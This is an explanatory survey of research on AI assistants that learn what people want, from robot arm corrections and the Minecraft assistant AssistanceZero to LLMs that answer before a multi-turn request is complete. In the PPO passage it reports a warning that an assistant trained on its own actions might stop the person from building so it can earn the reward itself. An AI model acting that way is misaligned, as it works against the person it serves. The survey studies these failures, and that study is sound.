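Sometimes none of the robot's features explains the push. If a person moves the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot's only features are height and tilt, either update will change the wrong weight. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot checks how well its known features explain each push. A sideways push that lowers the cup slightly is an inefficient way to lower it, so the robot treats the push as weak evidence, much like a choice with a low β in the model of Jeon and colleagues, and hardly changes its weights. In a study with people and a real robot arm, this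 reduced unintended learning.

A cautious robot avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it still has no feature for the cat. With *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a method published in 2020, the person can teach it the missing feature by moving the arm several times from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. The robot can then interpret the earlier push, which it could not explain during the movement, and use it to update the weights.

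Even this kind of teaching can be ambiguous. When someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they may also move it away from a cup next to the laptop. When Ngui and colleagues simulated this situation, no model learned from movements of the robot that only the laptop mattered. They therefore replay the same robot motion in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects. If the person moves the laptop out of the way and leaves the cup, the laptop must have been the problem. One of their models then learned a pattern close to the true one, while two others marked too wide an area as undesirable.

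A person can also move objects in the replay to express preferences that they couldn't express by pushing the robot, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop wherever the robot is. Editing a replay is slower than pushing the robot, but it gives clearer evidence of what the person wants. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving an object and moving the robot.

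### Reactions that arrive late

When a person pushes a robot to correct it, the push shows where in the movement they objected. A button press for "good" or "bad" doesn't show this, and because the person has to see and judge the action before pressing, the robot may be doing something else by then.

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict a trainer's ratings and chooses the actions with the highest predicted rating. To deal with the delay, it uses a probability distribution f over reaction times. If the press comes at time t, an action that lasted from time s to time e gets the weight

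w = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t − e to x = t − s

Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. Suppose a robot turns toward its charging dock, drives straight for two actions, then veers away just before the trainer presses "good". If each action lasts 0.2 seconds, the probabilities might be 15% for the turn, 35% and 45% for the two straight actions, and 5% for the veer. Driving straight then gets 80% of the credit, whereas a robot that credited only its latest action would learn to veer away. The robot still cannot tell which action the trainer liked, but over many presses the accidental pairings of actions with feedback should tend to average out. If the feedback came weeks later, there would be far too many candidate actions for a distribution of reaction times to help.

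Even a perfectly timed press does not have a fixed meaning. MacGlashan and colleagues, who introduced COACH in 2017, found that people rate an action relative to what the robot usually does. In one experiment, participants trained a virtual dog and gave more favourable feedback for the same mediocre behaviour when the dog had been improving than when it had been getting worse. COACH therefore interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

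A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q and V are values again, as they were for MERIT-IRL, so higher is better. V is the average of Q under the robot's current policy. Suppose Q is 10 for turning toward the dock and 4 for driving straight. If the robot does each half the time, V is 7 and turning has an advantage of 3, so it deserves clear praise. Once the robot turns 90% of the time, V is 9.4 and the advantage is only 0.6. If the robot then finds a shortcut with a Q of 12 and takes it 90% of the time, turning the other 10%, the advantage of turning falls to −1.8, and the trainer may now criticize turning even though they praised it earlier.

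A robot that treated each rating as a fixed score could unlearn a good habit when the praise stopped. COACH uses each rating to make the rated action more or less likely under the current policy, so the policy stays as it is when the praise stops. The meaning of a rating therefore depends on the policy at the time, which is a problem for anyone who stores ratings and later uses them to train a different policy. COACH allows for the person's reaction time by applying feedback to actions from a set number of steps earlier, and it can share credit with still earlier actions through a fading record of what the robot did.

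Taking control of a robot takes longer than pressing a button, because the person has to stop other work and understand the situation. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on the person as

B = L × C + D

where L is the time per switch of control, C is the number of switches and D is the time spent steering. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20L + 20, because each takeover needs a switch at the start and another at the end. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20.

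In one method, the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold, and takes control back only when the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold. In three simulated tasks, this led to about 60% fewer switches of control between robot and person than SafeDAgger, an earlier method that uses the same threshold in both directions. A program played the human supervisor, so the simulations did not measure how much time a person would need for each switch.

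### Household helpers that undid finished work

In household tasks, a helper has many more possible goals to consider. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) note in *NOPA* that helpers acting on uncertain guesses often get in the way, for instance by undoing goals the person has already achieved. They attribute this finding to Watch-And-Help, a 2021 challenge in which a helper watched a recording of a task and then helped someone with the same goal. If such a helper wrongly infers that the plates belong on the coffee table, it may take them off the kitchen table, where the person has just put them.

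NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance) has no recording to learn from and must infer the goal while it helps. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next for each. When the person does something that is not in a predicted plan, NOPA discards that guess. It generates a new set when no guesses are left or after 15 steps. The helper then compares possible subgoals, such as putting a plate on a table, by their value:

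value = p × (steps saved) − (helper's own steps) − w × (added disorder)

The probability p is the share of the remaining guesses that include the subgoal. The steps saved are the person's steps minus the helper's, or zero if the helper would be slower. Disorder is the difference between the current state of the home and its initial state, and w is its weight. Suppose the person would need 30 steps to fetch a plate and the helper would need 8. Ignoring disorder, the value of fetching the plate is 22p − 8, so the helper should fetch it only if p is above about 0.36. The penalty for disorder raises that threshold.

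This calculation lets the helper be useful before it knows the whole goal, though it usually waits at the start of a task. In one example, it infers that the person needs two plates but can't tell which table they are for, so it hands them to the person. If it picks up a fork and then finds that the person already has enough forks, it puts the fork back. When Puig and colleagues removed the incentive to return things, unnecessary changes to the home rose by 11.2%, although tasks took only slightly longer.

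In 100 test episodes in simulated apartments, NOPA sped up tasks more than every other method tested except a helper that knew the true goal. Its advantage over a helper that planned for only the most likely goal was larger when the neural network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and so made worse guesses. The 2026 household experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest the same.

Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials with ten human participants, and the three helpers they tested ranked in the same order as with a simulated person. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between real and simulated people, though ten episodes are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The helper could see every object in the apartment and everything the person did. A robot in a real home would miss some of this, so it would often have to wait longer to reach the same confidence.

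## A Minecraft assistant that builds before it knows the plan

The household helper NOPA considers 20 possible goals at a time, and the robot arms in shared control choose among a few objects. But someone making a small house in the block-building video game Minecraft could have any of more than 10^400 houses in mind. No assistant can list them all, and one that waits until it is sure of the plan will have little left to build. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set up the task as an assistance game and trained an assistant that starts building at the first hints of the plan.

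### Two players with one reward

The shared reward in an assistance game depends on something that only the person knows at the start, which Laidlaw and colleagues call θ. It could be a planned house or the tests that a piece of software has to pass. The person's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), chooses an action from the current situation s and θ. The assistant's policy, π_R(a_R | h), has only the history h of situations and actions so far. The two policies together have the value

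J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^{t−1} R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

where R is the shared reward at step t and γ is again the discount factor. If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant's best response is the policy that maximizes J. Nothing in J rewards the assistant for knowing θ. Learning about θ pays only if it leads to better actions.

The usual alternative is to learn a reward first and act on it later, with one module estimating what the person wants and another acting on that estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning normally works this way: the person demonstrates the task in one episode, and the robot attempts it in another. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues for a single policy that both learns the reward and acts. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. He also led the work on inferring preferences from the state of a room.

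His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask about the filling and then add it. If the crust takes 40 minutes, the filling takes 20 and Alice comes home after 45, the right pie is ready after 65 minutes. A robot that has to finish learning what she wants before it acts needs 105 minutes. A robot that guesses needs 60, but if the three fillings are equally likely, it will be wrong two times out of three.

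The acting module in a two-module system can receive a probability for each filling, so it may also start with the crust. But it treats those probabilities as final, so it can't plan to leave the pie open until Alice answers. Shah adds that alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting doesn't solve this if the modules still don't share their plans.

A single policy also lets the robot choose questions that matter to the task. A robot whose only goal was to learn θ might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed. It would learn about her preferences from both answers, but neither would affect dinner. The robot can also learn without asking. It can first put dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever Alice is planning, and fetch a mixing bowl once it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie.

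### What the argument assumes

Shah's argument is about optimal agents, and he says that computing what one would do is intractable in general. The assistant would have to keep a probability for every possible θ, update them all after each action and plan for everything it might learn later. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which θ is a hidden part of the situation and the person's behaviour is part of how the world changes. Large POMDPs are very hard to solve.

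The assistant also needs an accurate model of the person, π_H, because it uses that model to interpret every action. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still finding out what they like, as if trying slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot sees which machine the person plays but not the payout. A method that assumes the person already knows their preferences and chooses almost optimally can fail here, because an early choice may only be an experiment.

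De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that earlier assistance methods assumed the assistant already knew the person's biases. Their assistant infers the biases and the reward together during the episode, and it only gives advice, so the person can easily reject a bad suggestion. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it outperformed both an assistant that ignored biases and systems that learned the reward first and then took over. But De Peuter and Kaski cite an earlier proof that behaviour alone cannot always separate someone's biases from their preferences, so the assistant still needs some prior knowledge of the person.

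### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues use a building site that is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. The person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person sees the planned house, but the assistant sees only the site and the person's actions. The plans come from houses that people designed freely in an earlier study, and the test houses did not appear in training.

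The reward is the reduction in the number of placements and breakages still needed to finish the house, so placing a correct block earns +1 and placing a wrong one earns −1. If a block belongs in the plan with probability p, placing it has an expected immediate reward of 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. Many blocks pass that threshold long before the assistant knows the whole plan. For example, once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like.

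Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and makes those that led to higher rewards more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. As an assistant that could not see the plan, it built 0.0% of the test houses on average. The simulated person used 203 building actions with this assistant and 200 alone.

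An untrained assistant places and breaks blocks mostly at random. If one change in 20 is right, each change earns −0.9 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. The reward is also noisy because it includes whatever the person builds and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the assistant mainly learns that building loses points, so it stops building. It then has few chances to discover that a well-founded guess would earn points.

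The best version of PPO completed 7.2% of the house. It had an extra training term that encouraged correct blocks, and its reward counted only the assistant's own actions. Counting only those actions made the reward signal less noisy, but it also changed what the assistant was trained to maximize. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

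### Predicting the house and searching ahead

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on θ. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that takes the history so far and produces four outputs:

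- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- the probability of each block type at each position in the planned house
- a probability for each action the person could take next.

The third output gives the probability of each of ten possible contents at each of 1,100 positions. That makes 11,000 probabilities, so the network doesn't have to list 10^400 possible houses. These probabilities are enough to compute an expected reward because the reward counts each block separately.

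Before the assistant acts, it simulates possible continuations many times over:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that look good or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new state of the site and the expected reward, averaged over the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a continuation it has not yet tried, uses the network's estimate for everything after that, and updates the value of each action along the way.

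The network makes a new prediction of the house for each imagined history, so the search can account for what the person's later actions would reveal. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm could not do this, because its shortcut was to plan as if the true goal were about to become known.

During training, the simulator knows the real plan, so the network can learn to predict the house at every step, even if the assistant has placed no blocks. But when Laidlaw and colleagues added this prediction to PPO as a side task, no version built more than 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% with the same simulated person. AssistanceZero did just as well when they switched off its search after training, so by then the network had already learned what it could from the search.

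The assistant also needed to remember earlier steps. In a smaller test, the full version built 25.2% of the house, while a version without this memory scored −0.6% because its mistakes slightly outnumbered its correct blocks. This suggests that the order of the person's actions contains information about the plan that the half-built house does not.

### A simulated builder that resembles real ones

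The assistant trained with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to decide how that person should behave. They recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes, with an experienced player helping in half of the episodes, and compared eight models of a builder.

Two of the models were designed only to maximize the reward. They built much too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. One had finished 82% of a house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well, but their small errors accumulated. The best of these had finished 71% after 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. A combination of imitation and search came closest to real people's pace, with 26% finished after three minutes and 91% after 20.

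Laidlaw and colleagues then tested each assistant with all eight builders. Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing builders did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best overall. The result supports the warning about wrong models of the person, since an assistant trained to expect perfect play will misinterpret an ordinary builder's actions.

The table shows how the final assistant performed with the best combined model as the builder. The "autocomplete" assistant predicts the builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acts only when it is confident. The "imitation" assistant was further trained on recordings of the experienced player helping.

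| Assistant | Share of house it built | Builder's placements and breakages | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

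The gap between the two AI assistants probably overstates the advantage of assistance games over imitation in general, because the imitation assistant learned from only nine episodes of expert help. The participants also had a fixed plan in front of them, so the study did not test what happens when people decide what to build as they go.

### The wall that was too tall

In one episode, the assistant built the walls of a house too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then removed the others. Participants in the study singled out this ability to learn from a correction.

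Learning from corrections also reduces how sure the assistant needs to be before it acts. Suppose a wall is nine blocks long and the assistant doesn't know whether it should be three or four blocks high. If the assistant correctly adds a fourth row, the person saves nine placements. If the row is wrong and the assistant can't learn from corrections, the person has to break nine blocks, so adding the row saves effort on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the assistant clears the rest of the row after the person breaks one block, the row only has to be more than 10% likely to be right.

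The reward works similarly. The assistant loses 1 point for placing a wrong block and regains it by removing the block, so apart from the discount, the mistake only wastes time. Both calculations leave out the annoyance of an assistant that keeps building the wrong thing, and neither would hold for an action that nobody can undo.

### Learning a shared code over many rounds

AssistanceZero works well in tests but has no proven guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. Over time, the two can develop a code in which each of the person's actions signals what the assistant should do.

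Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over all the rounds, and α is the fraction of its reward that the players try to match. The algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. If the best pair would have earned 1,000 points, the target is 632, and players who earned 600 have a regret of 32.

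The number of possible pairs grows exponentially. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each action of the person. The person picks the entry that best suits the current preference, so a new entry adds less value when the menu already has more entries. Efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee only about 63% of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

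The players must also learn without a common controller. The person's algorithm changes its policy rarely, and the assistant's adapts quickly after each change. Regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree before the game on a code for announcing policy changes. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 points or 100 points, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows.

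These results have little bearing on a Minecraft builder, because they require the person to follow an algorithm too and allow only one action and one response per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a single fixed preference as an open problem. They also assume that earlier rounds do not influence later preferences, and prove that learning has fundamental limits without this assumption.

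### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant might avoid the problem of inferring θ by giving the person more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, meaning the influence of their actions on what happens later. The measure is

E[ Σ γ^t I(a_H ; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here s⁺ is a future situation, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the person's current action reveals about s⁺. Suppose someone turns left or right equally often, but a fallen shelf blocks one way, so they end up in the same room regardless. Their choice carries no information about where they will be. If the assistant moves the shelf and the two turns lead to different rooms, the choice carries one bit. The assistant can tell that moving the shelf is useful without knowing which room the person prefers.

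Assistants trained this way outperformed earlier empowerment methods in a grid world with obstacles, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper proves that over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that a person's goals are spread evenly over possible situations and that the person can eventually reach any of them. Real goals are more concentrated. Someone who wants one particular house gains little from being able to build many others, and an assistant that finishes the last wall of that house may even reduce the person's options.

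In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming. Their assistant writes the code that is easy to predict and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, they cut off a program that a person wrote and use a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23, so the assistant stops after the third piece.

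Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with a strong baseline, and 78% preferred it. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

The method never identifies a goal, but it still relies on a model's prediction of what the person would write next. The autocomplete assistant in Minecraft also acted only on confident predictions, and it built 2.3% of the house. The difference may be that code has a fixed order, so a predictable line is also the next line. A builder can place the same blocks in many orders, which makes the next block hard to predict even when the shape of the wall is obvious. In Minecraft, predicting the finished house is more useful than predicting the next move.

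## Language models that answer before the request is complete

The Minecraft assistant could act on guesses because it removed its wrong blocks after a single correction. A chatbot's first guess is often a complete answer, such as a finished program in response to the user's opening sentence. Even if the user ignores this answer, it remains part of the model's input for every later reply, so it can influence those replies as if the user had agreed to it.

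### A snowball problem in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took requests with known solutions and split them into pieces. One is a school arithmetic problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. Its five pieces are:

1. the question of how long it will take before Jay is ready
2. the fact that he will be fighting his sister
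3. his speed, 20 snowballs an hour
4. his target, 60 snowballs
5. the melting, which costs him 2 snowballs every 15 minutes.

After four pieces, the answer seems to be 60/20, or three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to redo the calculation.

Laban and colleagues presented each request in three ways. In the full condition, the model got the original text in one message. In the concatenated condition, it got all the pieces as a list in one message. In the gradual condition, which they call "sharded", it got at most one piece per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the gradual condition, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left. Nobody told the models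 that the requests would arrive in pieces.

The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions. The models wrote Python functions, database queries and commands for other software. They also solved arithmetic problems, captioned tables and summarised documents. Ten runs of each combination produced more than 200,000 conversations.

On average, scores were 39% lower in the gradual condition, where the request arrived one message at a time, than in the full condition. When the same words were concatenated into one message, scores were 95.1% of those in the full condition, which rules out the rewording as the main cause of the drop.

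Most of the fall came from inconsistency rather than lost ability. Laban and colleagues took the 90th percentile of each request's ten runs as the model's best-case score, which fell by only 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which they call unreliability, rose by 112%, so a good run and a bad run of the same request were about 50 points apart.

Unreliability in gradual conversations was still around 30 points when the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero for both the assistant and the simulated user. With full requests, setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

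GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once, so having several messages was not enough to cause the problem. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### What happens after an early answer

Laban and colleagues also grouped the gradual conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for programming and arithmetic, because in the other four tasks the models usually attempted an answer straight away.

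| Point in the conversation of the first attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

This pattern has exceptions, although the paper describes it as holding for every model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth period and 50.2 when it waited until the last. The figures also don't prove that waiting caused the higher scores, since a model may answer early more often on some problems than on others. And because a conversation ended at the first correct answer, a correct first attempt was also the last turn, so some quick successes may have been counted in the last group.

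The answers grew longer with each attempt, which suggests that the models were patching old answers instead of starting again. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters when the request was revealed gradually, compared with 668 when it was given all at once.

The strongest evidence that earlier replies do harm comes from a test in which the user restated the request. In one version, each user message repeated everything the user had said so far. In another, the conversation ran as usual until a final message that listed all the pieces of the request. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

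| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradual | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Gradual, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Gradual, then one message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last condition gives the model the same list as the concatenated condition. According to the conference version of the paper, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), the final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the list in a fresh conversation. The list contained all the information, so the remaining loss must have come from the earlier conversation. Warning the models at the start that requests might be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%.

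When a model struggles, Laban and colleagues advise users to have it collect everything they have told it, and then to start a new conversation with that text. A drawback of the restating message is that in a real conversation, nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

### How errors add up over a conversation

Suppose a language model has a 10% chance in each turn of making a wrong assumption that it never corrects, and that the turns are independent. The chance of getting through five turns without such an error is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the model instead corrects 60% of these errors, the chance of a lasting error falls to 4% per turn, and the chance of avoiding one over five turns rises to 0.96⁵, or about 82%. Over ten turns, the figures are 35% without correction and 66% with it. In this example, correcting 60% of errors has the same effect as making 60% fewer.

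Real conversations do not follow this pattern closely. In a further experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into between one and eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the second message. This suggests that the risk is not equal across turns. The first answer is probably the most dangerous because the model has the least information when it writes it. In the conference version, they add that these instructions were unusually complex, so even half of one left out a lot.

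A mathematical result about imitation learning describes a worse kind of compounding, in which one error causes others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that copies an expert's actions over T steps. In the situations the expert meets, the learner errs with probability ε. Its total cost is then at most

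expert's cost + T²ε

if the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. One factor of T is there because the learner can make its first error at any of T steps. The other is there because an error may lead to situations the expert never met, where the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. With ε at 1%, the bound allows 1 unit of extra cost over 10 steps and 25 units over 50.

This is a worst case. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterward. u is small when the expert could recover quickly from a wrong action. With u = 2, the extra loss in the 50-step example is at most 1 instead of 25. Ross and colleagues therefore let the learner act, then ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and add those answers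 to the training data.

The bound doesn't apply directly to the snowball problem, where the score depends only on the answer and is not a sum over steps. But it suggests why a model might handle complete requests well and its own mistakes badly. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, point out that most training data for language models consists of plain text or single exchanges, while people use the models in longer conversations. Such data contains few examples of a model recovering from its own wrong guess.

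### Replacing a model's replies with "Acknowledged"

The models in the 2025 experiment are now history. Kamath and colleagues, who chose the paper for an award, discussed concerns about its dated models but judged that its conclusions still mattered for the best current ones. A study from September 2026 supports them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a different team from the one that studied film recommendations, ran the full and gradual conditions on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average falls were:

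| Model | Fall from full to gradual |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

Both studies tested GPT-4o, whose average score across the six tasks fell by about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and graded only the last answer, while Laban and colleagues credited each conversation with its best answer. Because of these differences, the fair comparison is within the newer study, where Luna's fall was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. The problem is smaller in newer models but remains. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but didn't have the smallest fall, so a model that handles complete requests well won't necessarily handle gradual ones well.

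Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own replies cause the problem. They took finished gradual conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer, which should have been better if its earlier replies had been misleading it.

Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577, about a seventh of the average fall in the table. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on commands for other software and fell by 0.133 on programming. DeepSeek's average fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. Earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as wrong assumptions. A half-written program, for example,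 may be worth keeping.

The gain did not come from giving the model less to read. In a sample of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacement.

To find out which replies mattered, the researchers selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than it did with the full request. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Among the conversations with a right or wrong answer, 48.4% had at least one replacement that turned failure into success. Of all the replacements, 57.6% did not change the result and 10.8% made it worse. Helpful replacements were spread through the conversations, and a reply's distance from the end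 barely predicted its effect.

Some of these rescues are probably luck. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, which gave the model about six new attempts at a task it had failed once. If a plain rerun succeeded 10% of the time, six reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. But luck is unlikely to explain all the rescues. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, and 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

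The experiments support a limited form of error compounding. A single reply can cause a conversation to fail, and replacing that reply can fix it. But in more than a third of the selected failures, no single replacement helped, and removing all the earlier replies recovered little on average. Some conversations may contain several wrong replies that reinforce each other. In others, the model may be bad at combining details from many messages. The user's messages were fixed, so the experiments don't show how a person would have responded to a different reply.

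Evidence from real conversations also suggests that models could work without much of their earlier output. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of its answers while cutting the text the model had to read to about an eighth. In these conversations, 36.4% of the user's messages made sense on their own, whereas no piece of the snowball problem does. Everyday users therefore probably encounter premature answers less often than the experiments suggest.

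The size and cause of the fall also depend on the system around the model. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, that look up documents before each answer. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47%. The rewording that had done little harm in the 2025 experiment caused much of the loss in some of these systems, because a conversational phrase can be a poor search query. For some search methods, repeating the user's earlier messages nearly closed the gap.

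### A mismatch between user and model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame on a gap between what users express and what models understand. They split a model's behaviour into two factors:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clear request, which Liu and colleagues consider fairly stable. They attribute the fall to the second factor, the model's ability to work out what the request is.

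Liu and colleagues see early answers as a rational response to training. Developers reward models for being helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model that lacks details fills them in with what a typical user would want. The user then adds another detail without mentioning the mistake, and the model treats this as approval. When Jay's friend says that snowballs melt, they may be implying that "three hours" is wrong, but they don't say so. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model will only get better at predicting what the typical user wants, which doesn't help a user who wants something else.

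The proposed remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. On four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored above 90 with full requests but 48.5 with gradual ones, and the mediator raised the latter score to 72.6. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 73.9. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. Its score was 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a memory system that stored facts about the user.

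These results show that interpreting the conversation separately helps, but not why. Under one of the derived rules, the mediator collects details only from the user and ignores the assistant's replies. This also keeps the assistant's earlier answers from influencing its later ones, so the improvement fits the error-compounding account equally well. The gain of about 20 points is much larger than the gain from writing "Acknowledged", which suggests that restating the request adds something beyond deleting old replies, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

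The argument that information is missing is also stronger for the start of a conversation than for the end. After the fifth message, the model has every fact about the snowballs, and those facts are enough for a good answer when given in a single list. The remaining uncertainty is about how the user's last message relates to the model's previous answer, and it exists only because the model answered early. The two explanations therefore partly describe the same event, in which the model guesses what the user wants and the guess makes the user's next message harder to interpret.

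Training can reduce the problem even if size alone does not. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for answering correctly and for holding back when it can't yet do so. The method raised measured performance from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate at which the model rightly held back from 33.5% to 73.4%. A model that holds back can also ask a question, but it has to decide which questions are worth the user's time.

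### Finding the wrong turn

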